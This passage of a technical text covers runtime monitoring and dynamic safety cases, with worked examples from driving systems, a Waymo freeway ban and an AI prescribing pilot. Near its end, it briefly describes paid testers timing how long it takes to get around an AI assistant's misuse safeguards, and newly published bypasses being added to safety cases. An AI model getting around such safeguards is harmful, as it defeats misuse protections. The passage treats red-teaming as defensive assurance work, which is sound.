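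Some violations of a safety performance indicator (SPI) are visible only in data from the whole fleet, so an SPI differs from a safety monitor that switches off a function in one car. Koopman and Kane use the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A fleet whose true rate matched this budget would still have two or more incidents in 100 million km about 26% of the time, so analysts need to look at the trend.

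A violated safety performance indicator (SPI) is stronger evidence than a satisfied one because, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. Large safety cases also contain too many claims for each to have an SPI.

### From a claim to an indicator

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data happen to be available. Before release, developers go through the safety case's claims, evidence and context and identify what could defeat each one in operation. These operational challenges are defeaters that are not true yet but could become true. For each challenge, the developers decide what to monitor, how to judge it, and what result will trigger an investigation.

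In their example, an automated vehicle has to detect pedestrians, and the trigger is a miss rate 10% above the rate in the test. The vehicle did comfortably better in the test than the safety requirement, so the trigger fires while the vehicle still meets the requirement. The same rule would work for the cone detector, though with a smaller margin. The detector missed 4.34% of the cones in its test, so the trigger would be 4.78%, just below the 5% limit in G2. The other entries in this table are also illustrative.

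| Part of the cone case | Operational challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2 (finds at least 95% of the cones) | The detector does worse on the road than in the test | Cones that another sensor finds and the camera misses | More than 4.78% missed |
| CC1 (same configuration as in the test) | Somebody has changed the camera or the software | Repair records and software versions | Any unapproved change |
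| CC3 (representative images) | Road works have changed since the survey | Light, weather and cone designs in images from the road | Images unlike any in the test |
| C1 (no fog or snow) | The car uses the function in fog or snow | Weather whenever the function is active | Any such use |

The developers also have to choose how much data to collect before comparing it with the trigger. If they check after every 1,000 cones, an unchanged detector's miss rate will exceed the 4.78% trigger by chance about a quarter of the time. If they check after every 10,000, this will happen about 2% of the time. Checking every 1,000 cones would still catch a serious decline, such as a fall in recall to 94%, about 95% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent. Cones standing in rows would break that assumption and produce more false alarms.

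In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, when a trigger fires, the developers identify which claims it affects. They then either act or write a rebuttal into the safety case. They might argue that the camera's misses happened in very unusual weather, or that the lidar found every pedestrian the camera missed. Such a rebuttal may be right, but a team that writes one every month is gradually accepting a worse system than the one it approved.

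The method lets a reviewer trace every monitor back to a claim and see which claims have no monitor, but it cannot produce a monitor for a challenge that nobody foresaw. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) adds a step at the start, using Dempster-Shafer theory to represent the uncertainty in the safety case before looking for defeaters and defining SPIs. The paper demonstrates this on a construction zone function like the one in the cone example.

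### Claims that depend on the people who use the system

Some claims stay true only if operators use and maintain the system properly. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) introduced operational claim points for these claims. They look like assurance claim points and appear in the same places, usually on an item of context or evidence. Each one links to a separate argument about how the system will be used and maintained, which operators can read without the design details.

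In one example, a safety case claims that an insulin pump is safe for routine use, as defined in a context item. The designers can define routine use but cannot make patients follow the definition. The operational argument therefore covers hospital procedures for supervised patients, and training with regular check-ups for patients at home. Children and newly diagnosed patients have a check-up every three months, and established patients have one a year. The same item can need both a confidence argument and an operational argument. For the pump's hazard list, the confidence argument must show that the list was complete at release, and the operational argument must show that somebody will notice new hazards.

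The cone case needs an operational claim point on CC1. A garage that replaces a windscreen also removes the camera behind it, so the operational argument has to show that the mechanic puts the camera back in the right position and calibrates it. Evidence for this could come from training records and a check the car performs after each repair.

Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2025), in *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases*, applied the method to a published safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A block that absorbs the particle beam must cool down between experiments. Fenn and colleagues imagine that operators at first enforce a minimum waiting time by hand, which works while the operators are people who helped design the machine. Later operators may know less about the danger, become complacent, or come under pressure to run more experiments.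 If monitoring shows that experiments are starting too early, the engineers could install an automatic control that measures the block's temperature. The argument about operators would no longer be needed, but the new control would need a confidence argument. Fenn and colleagues stress that this history is speculation, so it illustrates how the two arguments interact but isn't evidence that the method prevents accidents.

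### Indicators that check the indicators

Since a set of SPIs can have gaps, Ratiu and colleagues wrote out the argument for relying on one and looked for defeaters. They then defined eight "meta-SPIs", which are monitors for signs that the indicators, or the people who handle them, are failing. Applied to cones, some of these signs would be:

- A car hits a cone, but no indicator lower in the safety case had given a warning.
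- New reports of missed cones arrive before the team has finished analysing earlier ones.
- Engineers cannot find the cause of a violation.
- The team corrects a problem, but the same indicator is violated again.

The second sign is useful because it reflects how the organisation works. An indicator that gives a month's warning is worth little if the analysis takes two months. The first sign is a lagging indicator, since it reveals a missing warning only after the collision. It is still worth having, because without it a team might repair the car and never ask why all the other indicators looked fine. The reason might be that the lidar meant to reveal the camera's misses cannot detect a fallen cone either.

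Ratiu and colleagues say their list is incomplete, and they have not yet validated it. Meta-SPIs also do not solve the underlying problem, because they may themselves need monitoring.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A team can also monitor the reasons for believing the safety case. Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, want a system to recognise by itself that it may be in a previously unknown hazardous condition, react at once and start a redesign. Herd and Heinemann report that their framework distinguishes monitors for known uncertainties, unknown uncertainties and assurance claim points. In the cone case, an assurance claim point monitor would check CC3 by comparing images from the road with the test images. Because it checks whether the test is still relevant, it could raise the alarm before the detector missed any cones.

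In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues apply a similar idea to formal verification, which proves that a model of the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts and that its sonar detector never misses obstacles or reports obstacles that aren't there. Each assumption has a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds.

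Some assumptions matter only in certain situations. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the obstacle has to be real and the measured distance accurate. If it has detected none, the monitor has to account for the possibility that one was overlooked. Ruchkin and colleagues explain this correctly, but their printed formula swaps the two cases. A monitor built from that formula would ignore overlooked obstacles when nothing had been detected.

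If the list of assumptions is complete and the monitors' probabilities are accurate, the combined confidence is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, since the vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails. Murky water can make the detector overlook obstacles and misjudge distances at the same time, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would be wrong. Summing the doubts would avoid this problem but give a more pessimistic result. Four relevant assumptions at 98% each would give a confidence of at least 92%. Ruchkin and colleagues planned to model the dependencies instead. Their position paper reports no measurements of how well the combined monitor works.

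### Revising the risk estimate and looking for drift

An indicator can show that a claim is in doubt without showing how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, therefore connect indicator data to a risk model that links causes, the barriers meant to stop them, and the resulting accidents. They want to detect practical drift, in which people relax one safety measure after another to get more out of a system. Because no accident follows at first, the system seems as safe as before.

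Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. If something obscures the markings, a backup should disconnect the network. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before release, the backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. The estimated probability that it works is 24/32, or 75%.
2. To save time on the runway, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the backup steps in.
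3. In the next ten taxi operations, the backup fails four times by the original standard. The new estimate is (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 71.4%.
4. The estimated probability of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%.
5. According to the risk model, the probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations.

The risk ratio is the new risk divided by the approved risk, here 1.49. The risk still falls into the category "low", so a team that looked only at categories would miss the increase. If the operators also delay the emergency braking, the risk rises to 24 per 100,000, a ratio of 15, which is no longer acceptable even though no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai suggest fitting a line to the risk ratio over time, because a steady rise would reveal drift early.

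Step 3 requires the team to keep counting failures by the original standard after it relaxes the backup. If the team also changed the definition of a failure, the drift would disappear from the data.

The ratio of 1.49 could easily be due to chance, because a backup that still worked 75% of the time would fail four or more times in ten operations about 22% of the time. Denney and Pai's software passes on only the average of each estimate, but they plan to include the uncertainty later. They set an SPI for the backup of no more than two failures in ten operations, which a backup that was still 75% reliable would violate 47% of the time.

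The example is also inconsistent about when the backup was needed. It counts six successes for the backup, but its estimate for obscured markings assumes they were obscured only four times. If the markings were obscured in all ten operations, the new estimate in step 4 should be 9.5%. If they were obscured in only four, the backup failed every time it was needed, and the estimate for the backup should fall to 67%. Analysts have to decide which events count as a trial before they update any probability.

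### An immediate penalty for violations

Herd and Heinemann update the claim directly, using opinions in subjective logic. Their SPI for the cone detector applies to one image, or frame, at a time. A frame violates the SPI if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the program counts the violations and updates the claim.

Suppose the claim starts with a belief of 0.80, a disbelief of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.16, and one of the ten frames is a violation:

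1. Nine successes and one failure give the SPI opinion (9/12, 1/12, 2/12), or (0.75, 0.083, 0.167).
2. Cumulative fusion with the claim's opinion gives (0.844, 0.067, 0.089).
3. The belief that the SPI does not hold is 0.083, the disbelief from step 1.
4. The penalty moves this share of the belief over to disbelief: 0.844 × 0.083 ≈ 0.070.
5. The updated opinion is (0.774, 0.137, 0.089).

The penalty is the refuting challenger, an operator that Herd and colleagues developed for defeaters. Step 4 uses the simple formula given earlier, which may differ in detail from the published one.

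Herd and Heinemann want every violation to lower confidence immediately and good frames to restore it gradually. They wanted a penalty because fusion alone can raise belief after a window with a violation. In step 2, belief rises from 0.80 to 0.844 because nine good frames outweigh one bad one.

Denney and Pai's update amounts to fusion without a penalty, since both add up successes and failures. The table gives the expected probability under both rules for three sets of data, counting half of the uncertainty as belief.

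| New data | Before | Adding up the counts | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten frames, no violation | 88.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Ten frames, one violation | 88.0% | 88.9% | 81.9% |
| Ten taxi operations, four failures | 75.0% | 71.4% | 48.4% |

The 48.4% figure for the backup is better understood as an alarm level. It would be hard to defend as an estimate, because the backup has worked in 30 of 42 trials. The difference is clearer over a longer period. If every window of ten frames contains one violation, belief falls from 0.77 after the first window to 0.55 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, whereas adding up the counts would bring it close to 0.90, the true share of good frames. Even with one violation in every tenth window, belief would fall to about 0.11 after 10,000 frames.

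The penalty also has more effect on a well-tested claim. If the claim starts with the opinion from the full cone test, one bad frame lowers belief from 0.956 to 0.876, as if the detector had missed nearly 200 more cones. Recovering would take about 4,400 frames without a violation. With the weaker opinion in the example, a single good window is enough to recover. Herd and Heinemann reduce this problem by adding uncertainty to the test result before they start updating.

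A quick reaction may be worth these distortions when a team is making a decision about the next few minutes or days, but adding up the counts is better for estimating long-term risk. Herd and Heinemann regard the two approaches as complementary, and a team can run both on the same data as long as nobody reads the alarm level as a probability.

Diemert's thesis offers a third option, which expresses belief in words. In Certus, an assessor can make belief in a claim depend on the current value of an indicator, for example "high" if the SPI for missed cones holds and "very low" if it does not. The team sets criteria for acceptable belief before operation begins, then monitors belief and decides how to respond. A rule this simple prevents a thousand good frames from building up false confidence, but it also prevents them from adding justified confidence unless someone writes a further rule.

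### The simulated cone drives

Herd and Heinemann tested their rule in a driving simulator with a real detector. In the main scenario, the detector missed several cones, and belief in the claim dropped immediately, then recovered slowly. By the end, the opinion was more certain than at the start, but belief was lower. In three further scenarios, repeated violations turned uncertainty into disbelief, and a drive without violations turned it into belief. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained because there was too little data.

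The rule therefore behaves as designed, but the scenarios do not show how often it would raise a false alarm, or whether belief would fall early enough to prevent an accident.

The simulator also supplied the position of every cone, so the program could count the misses exactly. A car on the road doesn't have this information, but it could compare the camera with a lidar, or check whether a cone detected at 20 metres had also been detected at 60. Both methods overlook cones that no sensor ever detects, which are the most dangerous.

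Successive frames are not independent either. If a lorry hides most of the cones for one second, a camera taking ten frames a second records ten violations. With the simple formula, this one event lowers belief from 0.80 to 0.07. Herd and Heinemann assume that the windows are independent and want to drop this assumption in future work. Until then, it would be safer to count each set of road works as one observation.

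The choice of threshold also matters, because a detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the SPI, although its recall would be far below the 95% in G2. The published procedure also counts a frame without any cones as a success, so confidence in the detector could keep rising while the car drives along an empty road. Developers could easily correct this by leaving out such frames. To check G2 itself, they would still need to count missed cones over a longer period, as in the table of operational challenges.

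### Evidence that gets old

Test results can lose their value even if no new data contradict them. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty of an opinion as time passes without fresh evidence. The choice of method makes a large difference. If the team halves the counts from the cone test every year, about 73 successes and 3 failures are left after five years, and uncertainty has risen only from 0.001 to 0.026. If it instead reduces belief and disbelief by 10% a year, uncertainty rises to 0.10 after one year and 0.41 after five.

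No formula can determine the right discount rate, because cones do not change at a steady pace. A road authority may use the same design for ten years and then replace it within months. A monitor that detects new designs is therefore better than a fixed rate. Herd and Heinemann also mention using such monitors to prompt a reassessment. Discounting by age makes sense as a fallback for changes that nobody monitors.

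Developers can learn of a problem with a safety case before any indicator changes. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, developers need a way to deal with threats and vulnerabilities that people discover after release. If a researcher publishes a new way to get around a model's safeguards, the developers should add it to the safety case as a defeater straight away, even if the indicators look normal, because attackers may not have tried it yet.

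### Counting the same event twice

A missed cone can appear in the data as a missed detection, an emergency stop and a collision. If a team uses all three as independent evidence about the same claim, it counts one event three times. Reports of the same incident from the car and its driver are not independent by Herd and colleagues' definition either, even though they come from different sources.

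Herd and Heinemann recommend giving leading and lagging indicators separate sub-claims under a common parent claim. Missed detections could then lower confidence immediately, while collision rates would update their own sub-claim at scheduled reviews. Both sub-claims still affect confidence in the parent claim, however, and Herd and Heinemann leave the handling of correlations between them to future work. In the meantime, a team can number incidents and check whether the calculation counts any of them more than once.

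Their own rule deliberately counts every violation twice, first as a failure in the fusion and then as the reason for the penalty. This is acceptable for an alarm, provided that the claim above it does not penalize the same frames again.

### When an update changes the system

If the developers retrain the detector on the cones it missed, the existing operating record covers only the old version. UL 4600 requires them to store SPI data with the version that produced them, and to consider whether an update calls for changes to the SPIs themselves. The developers can no longer use the retraining images as an independent test.

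After an update, a reasonable approach is to discount the old record according to how much the developers trust it to apply to the new version, and to test both versions on the same images to see where they differ. Discarding the whole record would be wasteful if the update only changed the colour of a warning light. But a retrained version may find fallen cones and miss some upright ones that the old version found, so it would be careless to keep the whole record after retraining.

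Frequent software updates can make monitoring ineffective. Suppose a fleet passes 2,000 cones a week and receives new software every fortnight. Each version will pass only about 4,000 cones before it is replaced, but the developers need 10,000 for a reliable comparison with the trigger. They would have to update less often, collect data from more cars, or show that the versions are similar enough to pool their results.

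Changes in how people use the system have a similar effect. If drivers learn to switch the function off when it rains, the fleet's recall will improve even though the detector is the same. Developers should therefore compare results under the same conditions before concluding that an update worked.

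## Turning confidence into operational limits

When new data change the confidence in a claim, someone has to decide whether the system may keep operating as before. For the cone detector, the developer can let it continue, lower the car's speed at road works, rule out its use in a condition such as night, have a driver supervise, or switch the function off.

### Choosing among the possible actions

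*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) discusses a self-driving car that reaches emergency road works on a highway. The car can lower its maximum speed, leave everything except lane keeping to the driver, or do both. The guidance calls the extra restrictions that apply in such a situation a "reduced operating domain". For example, a shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors may still carry its passengers to a safe place, but only slowly.

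The right action depends on what is in doubt. Driving more slowly helps if the detector finds cones late, because a slower car needs less distance to stop, but it helps much less if the detector never finds fallen cones.

Adding human oversight works only if the human has enough time to respond. Hawkins and colleagues mention that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost a kilometre. A driver can take over before road works that the car knows about, but not in time when the car first fails to detect a cone. People are also poor at watching a system that rarely requires intervention, and they lose skills they no longer practise. A developer who relies on a supervising driver has to add claims about that driver to the safety case.

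Some limits adjust continuously. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren start from an acceptable frequency for each kind of loss, such as a collision. The car estimates how likely each loss is in its current situation and restricts its driving so that the fleet stays within those frequencies. For example, it would slow down where an animal might run into the road, even if it hasn't detected one. This avoids abrupt changes between "allowed" and "forbidden", but the estimates have to be reliable. The paper lists how to calculate the restrictions while driving as an open research question.

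### Thresholds and the cost of being wrong

A permission is wrong if the system turns out to be unsafe, and a restriction is wrong if the system was safe all along. Let p be the confidence that the system is safe enough in some condition, C the cost of a wrong permission and R the cost of a wrong restriction. Permission has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and restriction has an expected cost of p × R. Permission is therefore the better choice when:

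p > C / (C + R)

If a wrong permission is 19 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the threshold is 95%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. The team can only roughly estimate how bad each error is, but to use the formula they at least have to discuss it. A wrong restriction is rarely harmless. For example, if the cone detector is switched off, a human drives through the road works, and human drivers also hit cones and workers.

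The team should set the thresholds before it sees the data. A manager who chooses a threshold after learning that confidence is 93% can easily find reasons for 90%. For each limit, the team should write down the claim, the threshold, the minimum amount of data, the action, and who is allowed to overrule it.

Widening a limit should require more evidence than narrowing it. A single threshold would be enough if confidence figures were perfectly accurate and switching had no drawbacks. But a team that wants to reopen a condition can check its figures every week, and eventually they will look good by chance. The evidence for widening is also less direct, because a function that is switched off at night produces no data from ordinary use at night. The developer has to rely on test drives or on shadow mode, in which the component runs without controlling the car. A reasonable rule for the cone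 detector is to withdraw a permission when confidence falls below 95%, and to grant or restore one only when confidence is above 99%.

### Separate estimates for separate situations

A developer can exclude night operation only if it has a separate estimate for night. The CUBICS method (Herd and colleagues, August 2026) produces such estimates by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as rain at night, and keeping a subjective-logic opinion for each. It then uses deduction to combine these into an overall opinion, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

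They first tried this on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates, and after 5,000 trials the estimates had settled close to the true values. The simulated data obeyed the method's assumptions, so this mainly confirms that the calculation works. The more useful test was the one on driving images that revealed the detector's poor recall in fog. It used 10,000 images, sorted by weather and time of day, and the results for people included:

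| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Combining the situations by deduction gives the same overall recall as pooling all the images, but about 21 times the uncertainty. That uncertainty is still only 0.0017, so the overall figure would cause little concern.

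In Herd and colleagues' table, the detector found only five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. If those people were independent cases, recall in this condition would be below about 42% with 95% confidence, far under the overall 65%. That is strong enough evidence to exclude the condition, yet the paper lists it among the situations where recall "appears adequate" but uncertainty is high. To allow it again, the developer would need many more images and a better detector.

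The method also depends on knowing which situation the car is in. If the car assigns an 80% probability to rain, CUBICS counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Each estimate therefore mixes data from both conditions. Suppose the detector fails 10% of the time in rain and 1% in dry weather, both are equally common, and the car always assigns an 80% probability to the true weather. The estimates then settle at 8.2% for rain and 2.8% for dry weather, which makes rain look safer than it is.

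Wrong labels distort the estimates most in rare situations, and the counts in Herd and colleagues' table suggest that they can make those estimates overconfident. Herd and colleagues concluded otherwise after moving up to half of the clear-daytime results into other situations. They found that wrong labels mostly make the estimates less distinct. But if 1% of the people seen on clear days were wrongly labelled as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall in fog would rise from 0.25 to 0.51. With 10%, it would be 0.63 and the uncertainty would drop from 0.083 to below 0.005. A developer who saw those figures might allow driving in fog.

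Dividing the ODD more finely leaves less data for each part. Five conditions with three values each make 243 situations, so the 2,440 cones in the original test would average about ten per situation. Developers should therefore divide the ODD only where they expect a difference in performance and could act on it. Separately, CUBICS gives a missed pedestrian beside the car the same weight as one far away, and it never discounts old results.

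### Live confidence in a parking system

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) calculates confidence from current conditions. Its example is automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a handover area and the car parks itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian, so a neural network detects obstacles and triggers the emergency brake.

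The method begins with hazards. For a collision with a hidden pedestrian, the developers trace the causes to measurable conditions, such as light, rain, fog and speed, and divide each condition into ranges. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 0.77 cm per hour, and the densest fog category covers visibility below 60 metres.

They then attach a Bayesian network to each of three assurance claim points in the safety case:

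- Data: Does the dataset cover the relevant situations?
- Model: How much do the neural network's answers vary when parts of it are randomly switched off?
- Testing: How close are the outputs to the correct answers?

Experts provide the initial probabilities, which simulations can refine. While the car is driving, the program enters the current conditions into the networks. If it starts to rain, the program sets the weather node to "rainy" and the confidence changes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in a driving simulator with a script that changed the weather.

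This connects the confidence argument to the operational design domain, and an engineer can look up which condition lowered the confidence figure. But the study sets no threshold at which the car should slow down or stop. The figure is calculated from expert opinion about the weather, and the study does not check whether the car fails more often when confidence is low.

Some details would also need correcting before anyone relied on them. The study measures data coverage as the share of samples that show a relevant situation, so a thousand pictures of the same wet car park would score 100%. It also uses decision trees to learn better ODD boundaries from simulations, but the printed rules contradict each other. In dry weather, one rule forbids a drive at 60 km/h that another allows. At the same speed in heavy rain, the rules allow driving in thicker fog but not in clearer air, if the fog value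 is visibility in metres, as in the study's table. An engineer has to review learned limits like these before a car uses them.

### The cone detector loses its night permission

Suppose the developers add the missing claim about cones beside the lane to the original safety case. A pass through road works counts as a failure if the detector finds such a cone too late for a comfortable stop. The developers allow failures at no more than 2% of road works, with separate limits for day and night. They count failures per road works rather than per cone because misses within one row of cones are not independent. The figures are illustrative. The calculation starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

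| | Day | Night | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 8 failures in 1,000 | 1 in 350 | 9 in 1,350 |
| Confidence that the rate is at most 2% | 99.8% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| First months in service | 18 in 2,000 | 11 in 250 | 29 in 2,250 |
| Confidence from all the data | over 99.99% | 43% | over 99.99% |

Both permissions passed the 99% threshold at release. After the first months, confidence at night is far below 95%, so the detector loses its night permission but keeps its daytime one. This holds however much weight the old test gets, because the new night data alone would give a confidence of about 0.5%. An assessor who looked only at the last column would have missed the drop in confidence at night.

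The developers then retrain the detector and collect new results at night while a human drives. They need 227 road works without a failure to reach 99% confidence, or 329 with one failure. The retrained detector might do worse by day, so before installing it they should also test whether the daytime permission still holds.

### Keeping limits from flickering

Suppose the new version of the detector passes 227 road works at night without a failure, the car regains its night permission, and the detector fails at the next road works. Confidence drops from 99.0% to 94.4%. With a single threshold of 95%, the car would lose its permission and get it back after seven more successes. A driver could not keep track of when the function was available, and each change would add a handover. If regaining permission requires 99% confidence, the detector needs 101 more successes.

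The team also needs a minimum evidence window, which sets how much data it must collect before it may change a limit. Without one, a single unlucky failure could suspend night operation, even with the two thresholds. If the team looked at only ten road works at a time, one failure would mean a rate of 10%, yet a detector with a true failure rate of 1% would fail at least once in ten about 10% of the time. If the team instead looks at 100 road works and acts on five or more failures, the same detector causes a false alarm only about 0.3% of the time. This rule would catch a detector whose failure rate had risen to 10% in 98% of cases, but one at 5% in only 56%, so the team also needs to follow the overall record.

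A detector that has become dangerous keeps operating while the window fills with data. The team can reduce the speed after the first failure, a minor restriction that is easy to reverse, and exclude night driving only when the window is full. Some events, such as a car driving into a closed lane where people are working, should prompt action immediately, without waiting for 99 more road works.

When a limit depends on a sensor reading, a system can also move in and out of its limits within seconds. In drizzle, the reading may cross the permitted value many times a minute. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its limits for a minimum time after repeated crossings, and erring towards detecting the boundary early. They also recommend a margin for sensor error. For instance, a drone that can fly in winds of 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its limit.

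### California closes the freeways to Waymo

In November 2026, California made a decision much like the one in the cone example. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) removed freeways from Waymo's permit but still allowed its vehicles on city streets. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV called the vehicles an "imminent hazard".

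The DMV's main reason was that the problem had come back. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May, after which Waymo took its cars off freeways and prepared a software update. Waymo later resumed freeway service. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV on "recurring incursions" despite these corrections. A problem that returns after its repair is one of the warning signs that Ratiu and colleagues would monitor, because it casts doubt on both the system and the developer's explanation.

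Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure could be correct and still not support a claim about freeway construction zones, because it averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles. The last column of the cone table has the same problem.

In these reports, neither the DMV nor Waymo gives a level of confidence or the number of construction zones that Waymo's cars passed correctly. The failure rate was 1.3% if the 13 incidents happened in 1,000 passes, but 0.013% if they happened in 100,000. The ban is defensible even without a rate, because people work in closed lanes and wrongly allowing the cars to operate could kill them. But the ban also means that some passengers will now travel with human drivers, and more of them will be injured if Waymo's figures hold for freeways.

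Widening the ODD took much longer than narrowing it. The DMV closed the freeways six days after the incident on Route 101. It approved a larger ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, in which the company asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to accept its updated passenger safety plan. The Commission approved that request on 14 August 2026, 198 days after Waymo filed it (CPUC, 2026). Part of the difference comes from having two regulators, so it doesn't only reflect how much evidence each decision needed.

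California's newer rules quantify some of the required evidence. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply for deployment. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles in each phase. If a certain kind of failure never occurs in 50,000 miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one in 16,700 miles. This limit is useful for assessing common errors but nearly useless for fatal crashes. The test miles also provide little evidence about construction zones unless the route contains many of them.

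The same rules allow a limit that does not depend on an estimate of confidence. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles during an incident, and any vehicles already inside must leave.

The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to them. Potter mentions no timeline and no figure for "reliably". If "reliably" meant at most one failure in 1,000 construction zones, Waymo would need nearly 3,000 passes without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

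### Utah loosens physician review in steps

Utah began with a tight limit and planned in advance how to relax it. In October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in a pilot, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm an error can do.

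These steps are numbers of patients, not levels of confidence, but they can be converted. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

- After 100 cases without an error: 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%
- After 500 cases without an error: 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

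A single error would raise these bounds to about 4.7% and 0.9%. A 3% bound may be low enough to stop checking prescriptions in advance if an error means a cream that does not work very well, but not if it means one that causes a severe allergic reaction.

The bounds also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they noticed only 80%, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 cases with no recorded errors would be 3.7%. Rare errors could also be missing from the record, since a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The order of the steps is sensible because physicians can stop a bad prescription while the bound is still loose. The pilot also needs a rule for how many errors would delay the next step or return the pilot to the previous one.

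### Limits for frontier AI

A developer can limit how a frontier model is used by holding back its release, restricting access to certain users, removing tools such as the ability to run code, or adding safeguards that block some requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims to justify deployments with safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. It describes inability arguments, which are based on the model lacking a dangerous ability, and a second kind of case for models that have such an ability, which relies on measures to prevent its misuse.

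Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out the second kind in a paper written with the UK AI Security Institute. A hypothetical developer proceeds as follows:

1. Set a threshold for the expected harm that the AI assistant may add.
2. Pay testers to get around the safeguards, and record how much time they need.
3. Use a model of how that effort discourages misuse to estimate the added harm.
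4. Release the assistant only if the estimate is below the threshold.
5. Keep testing after release. If the estimate is heading for the threshold, improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

In the last step, the developer acts on a forecast, since it needs time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so reacting within a month would be fast enough. They call the month an arbitrary placeholder and admit it would be too slow for harm that somebody could cause within days.

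Their evidence that the developer will react within a month is the developer's own policy, which shows what the company intends to do. They recommend practising the response before release, and a successful drill would be much better evidence. Barrett and colleagues' calculation for a seven-day response showed how much confidence each part of such a claim needs.

The example has a numerical threshold for risk but no figure for confidence that the true risk is below it. It relies instead on conservative expert estimates throughout. Clymer and colleagues describe the results as highly uncertain and warn that overly cautious evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. One printed formula also needs correcting. The added harm is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it, but the formula for the risk without it uses the success rate of people who have an assistant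 without safeguards. Anyone who copied it would conclude that a safeguarded assistant never adds risk.

### Keeping the case up to date, and a critique

A safety case for a frontier model can quickly become outdated because developers discover new abilities after training and users find new ways to apply them. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on proposals for dynamic safety cases and link claims to live measurements. One tool would update the case, another would let regulators or auditors check it, and a register would store the approved versions. They also point out that a company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. The product's owner could set a limit that bars automatic switches to a new model version until the main tests have been repeated.

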